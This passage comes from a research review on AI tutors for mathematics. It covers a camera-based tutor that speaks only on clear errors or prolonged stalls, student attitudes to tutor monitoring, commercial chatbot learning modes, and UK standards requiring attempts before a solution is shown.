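Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, built an AI tutor with strict rules about when to speak. Learners worked on calculus problems with pen and paper under a phone camera. The tutor checked the page at regular intervals and waited by default. If it saw a clear and consequential error, it could point out the fault and give one hint, but not the correction. It could also speak if the learner had stayed stuck at the same step through several checks. A pause alone wasn't enough, because people pause to think. This is close to the bandwidth feedback used in movement experiments,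 with the importance of the error as the threshold.

The tutor made 5,047 checks across its 40 users and chose to wait after 96% of those checks. Because it checked so often, it still sent 167 messages over about 250 attempted problems, or two for every three problems. All but ten of the messages pointed out an error. People who received them mostly thought the messages helped (5.5 out of 7) and didn't think they interrupted (2.5 out of 7). Twelve of the 40 users wanted the tutor to take the initiative more.

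Kotalwar and colleagues compared a proactive tutor with one that could see the page but spoke only when asked, and with one that couldn't see the page. All 117 people took a nine-question test without AI before and after a 35-minute session. The average score rose from 3.3 to 4.6. After adjusting for the first test, the proactive group scored 4.9, the group whose tutor saw the page but waited scored 4.2, and the group whose tutor couldn't see it scored 4.7. These differences were not statistically significant. The experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 1.3 points or more, so it could have missed a useful benefit or a moderate harm. The second test also came straight after the session, so it didn't measure longer-term retention.

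The 96% shows that a model can keep quiet when it has exact conditions for speaking. It doesn't contradict Teo and colleagues, whose teachers had a different task, no such conditions and only one chance to speak.

A tutor that offers help before students ask also has to monitor them, and students care what it monitors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, surveyed 330 secondary school students in China. About three-quarters would let an AI tutor use their problem-solving steps or their usual mistakes, but only 35% would let it track whether they were paying attention. When stuck, 66% wanted hints and 3% wanted the answer. If a tutor could tell that they were stuck, 52% wanted it to start with small hints and build up, as CoMeT's ladder does, and 24% wanted help only on request.

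The 3% looks too good to be true next to the 440 students who pressed "See Solution". The two groups differ in age, country and subject, and the Chinese students got the survey through their teachers. But what people want from a tutor in general may also differ from what they want late at night with homework due. A tutor could ask a student at the start of term how much help she wants, use her answer to set its defaults, and remind her of that preference when she asks for a solution.

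### Learning modes and official standards

The companies behind the main chatbots now offer learning modes. Anthropic introduced one in April 2025 in its version of Claude for universities. It asks students how they would approach a problem before helping them. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. It gives hints, asks guiding questions, explains in stages and checks what the student has understood. Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August 2025. It breaks a problem into steps and asks questions along the way.

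All three began as options beside the ordinary chatbot. Kapoor and colleagues' course had the limits on by default and let students turn them off, but in these products students have to turn them on. People tend to keep default settings, so this difference may matter as much as how well the mode teaches. Students who choose a learning mode are also likely to be the ones who would have worked hard anyway, so comparing them with other users would make the mode look better than it is.

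Evidence about commercial learning modes is indirect, because Kapoor, Eastwood, Hou, Kotalwar and their colleagues tested tutors they had built or adapted. Kotalwar and colleagues mention a UK classroom trial that detected no difference between support from human tutors and support from LearnLM, a Google language model tuned for teaching. Human tutors supervised LearnLM's messages, though, which nobody does for a student using Guided Learning alone at home. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school trial also resembles these modes, and it neither raised nor lowered exam scores much.

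In January 2026 the UK's Department for Education added cognitive development to its product safety standards for generative AI in schools and colleges, out of concern that pupils would let AI do their thinking for them. The standards favour tools that give help gradually and have pupils try a problem before seeing a full solution.

That rule fits the experiments, since the plain chatbots that gave answers on request did the most harm. But a pupil can get around it by typing "idk" three times, which the software records as three attempts before giving the solution. Hou and colleagues' results suggest a stricter version, in which the tutor checks that an attempt addresses the question it asked. A school choosing between products would learn more from pupils' scores on a test taken a few weeks later with the AI switched off than from the number of attempts recorded.
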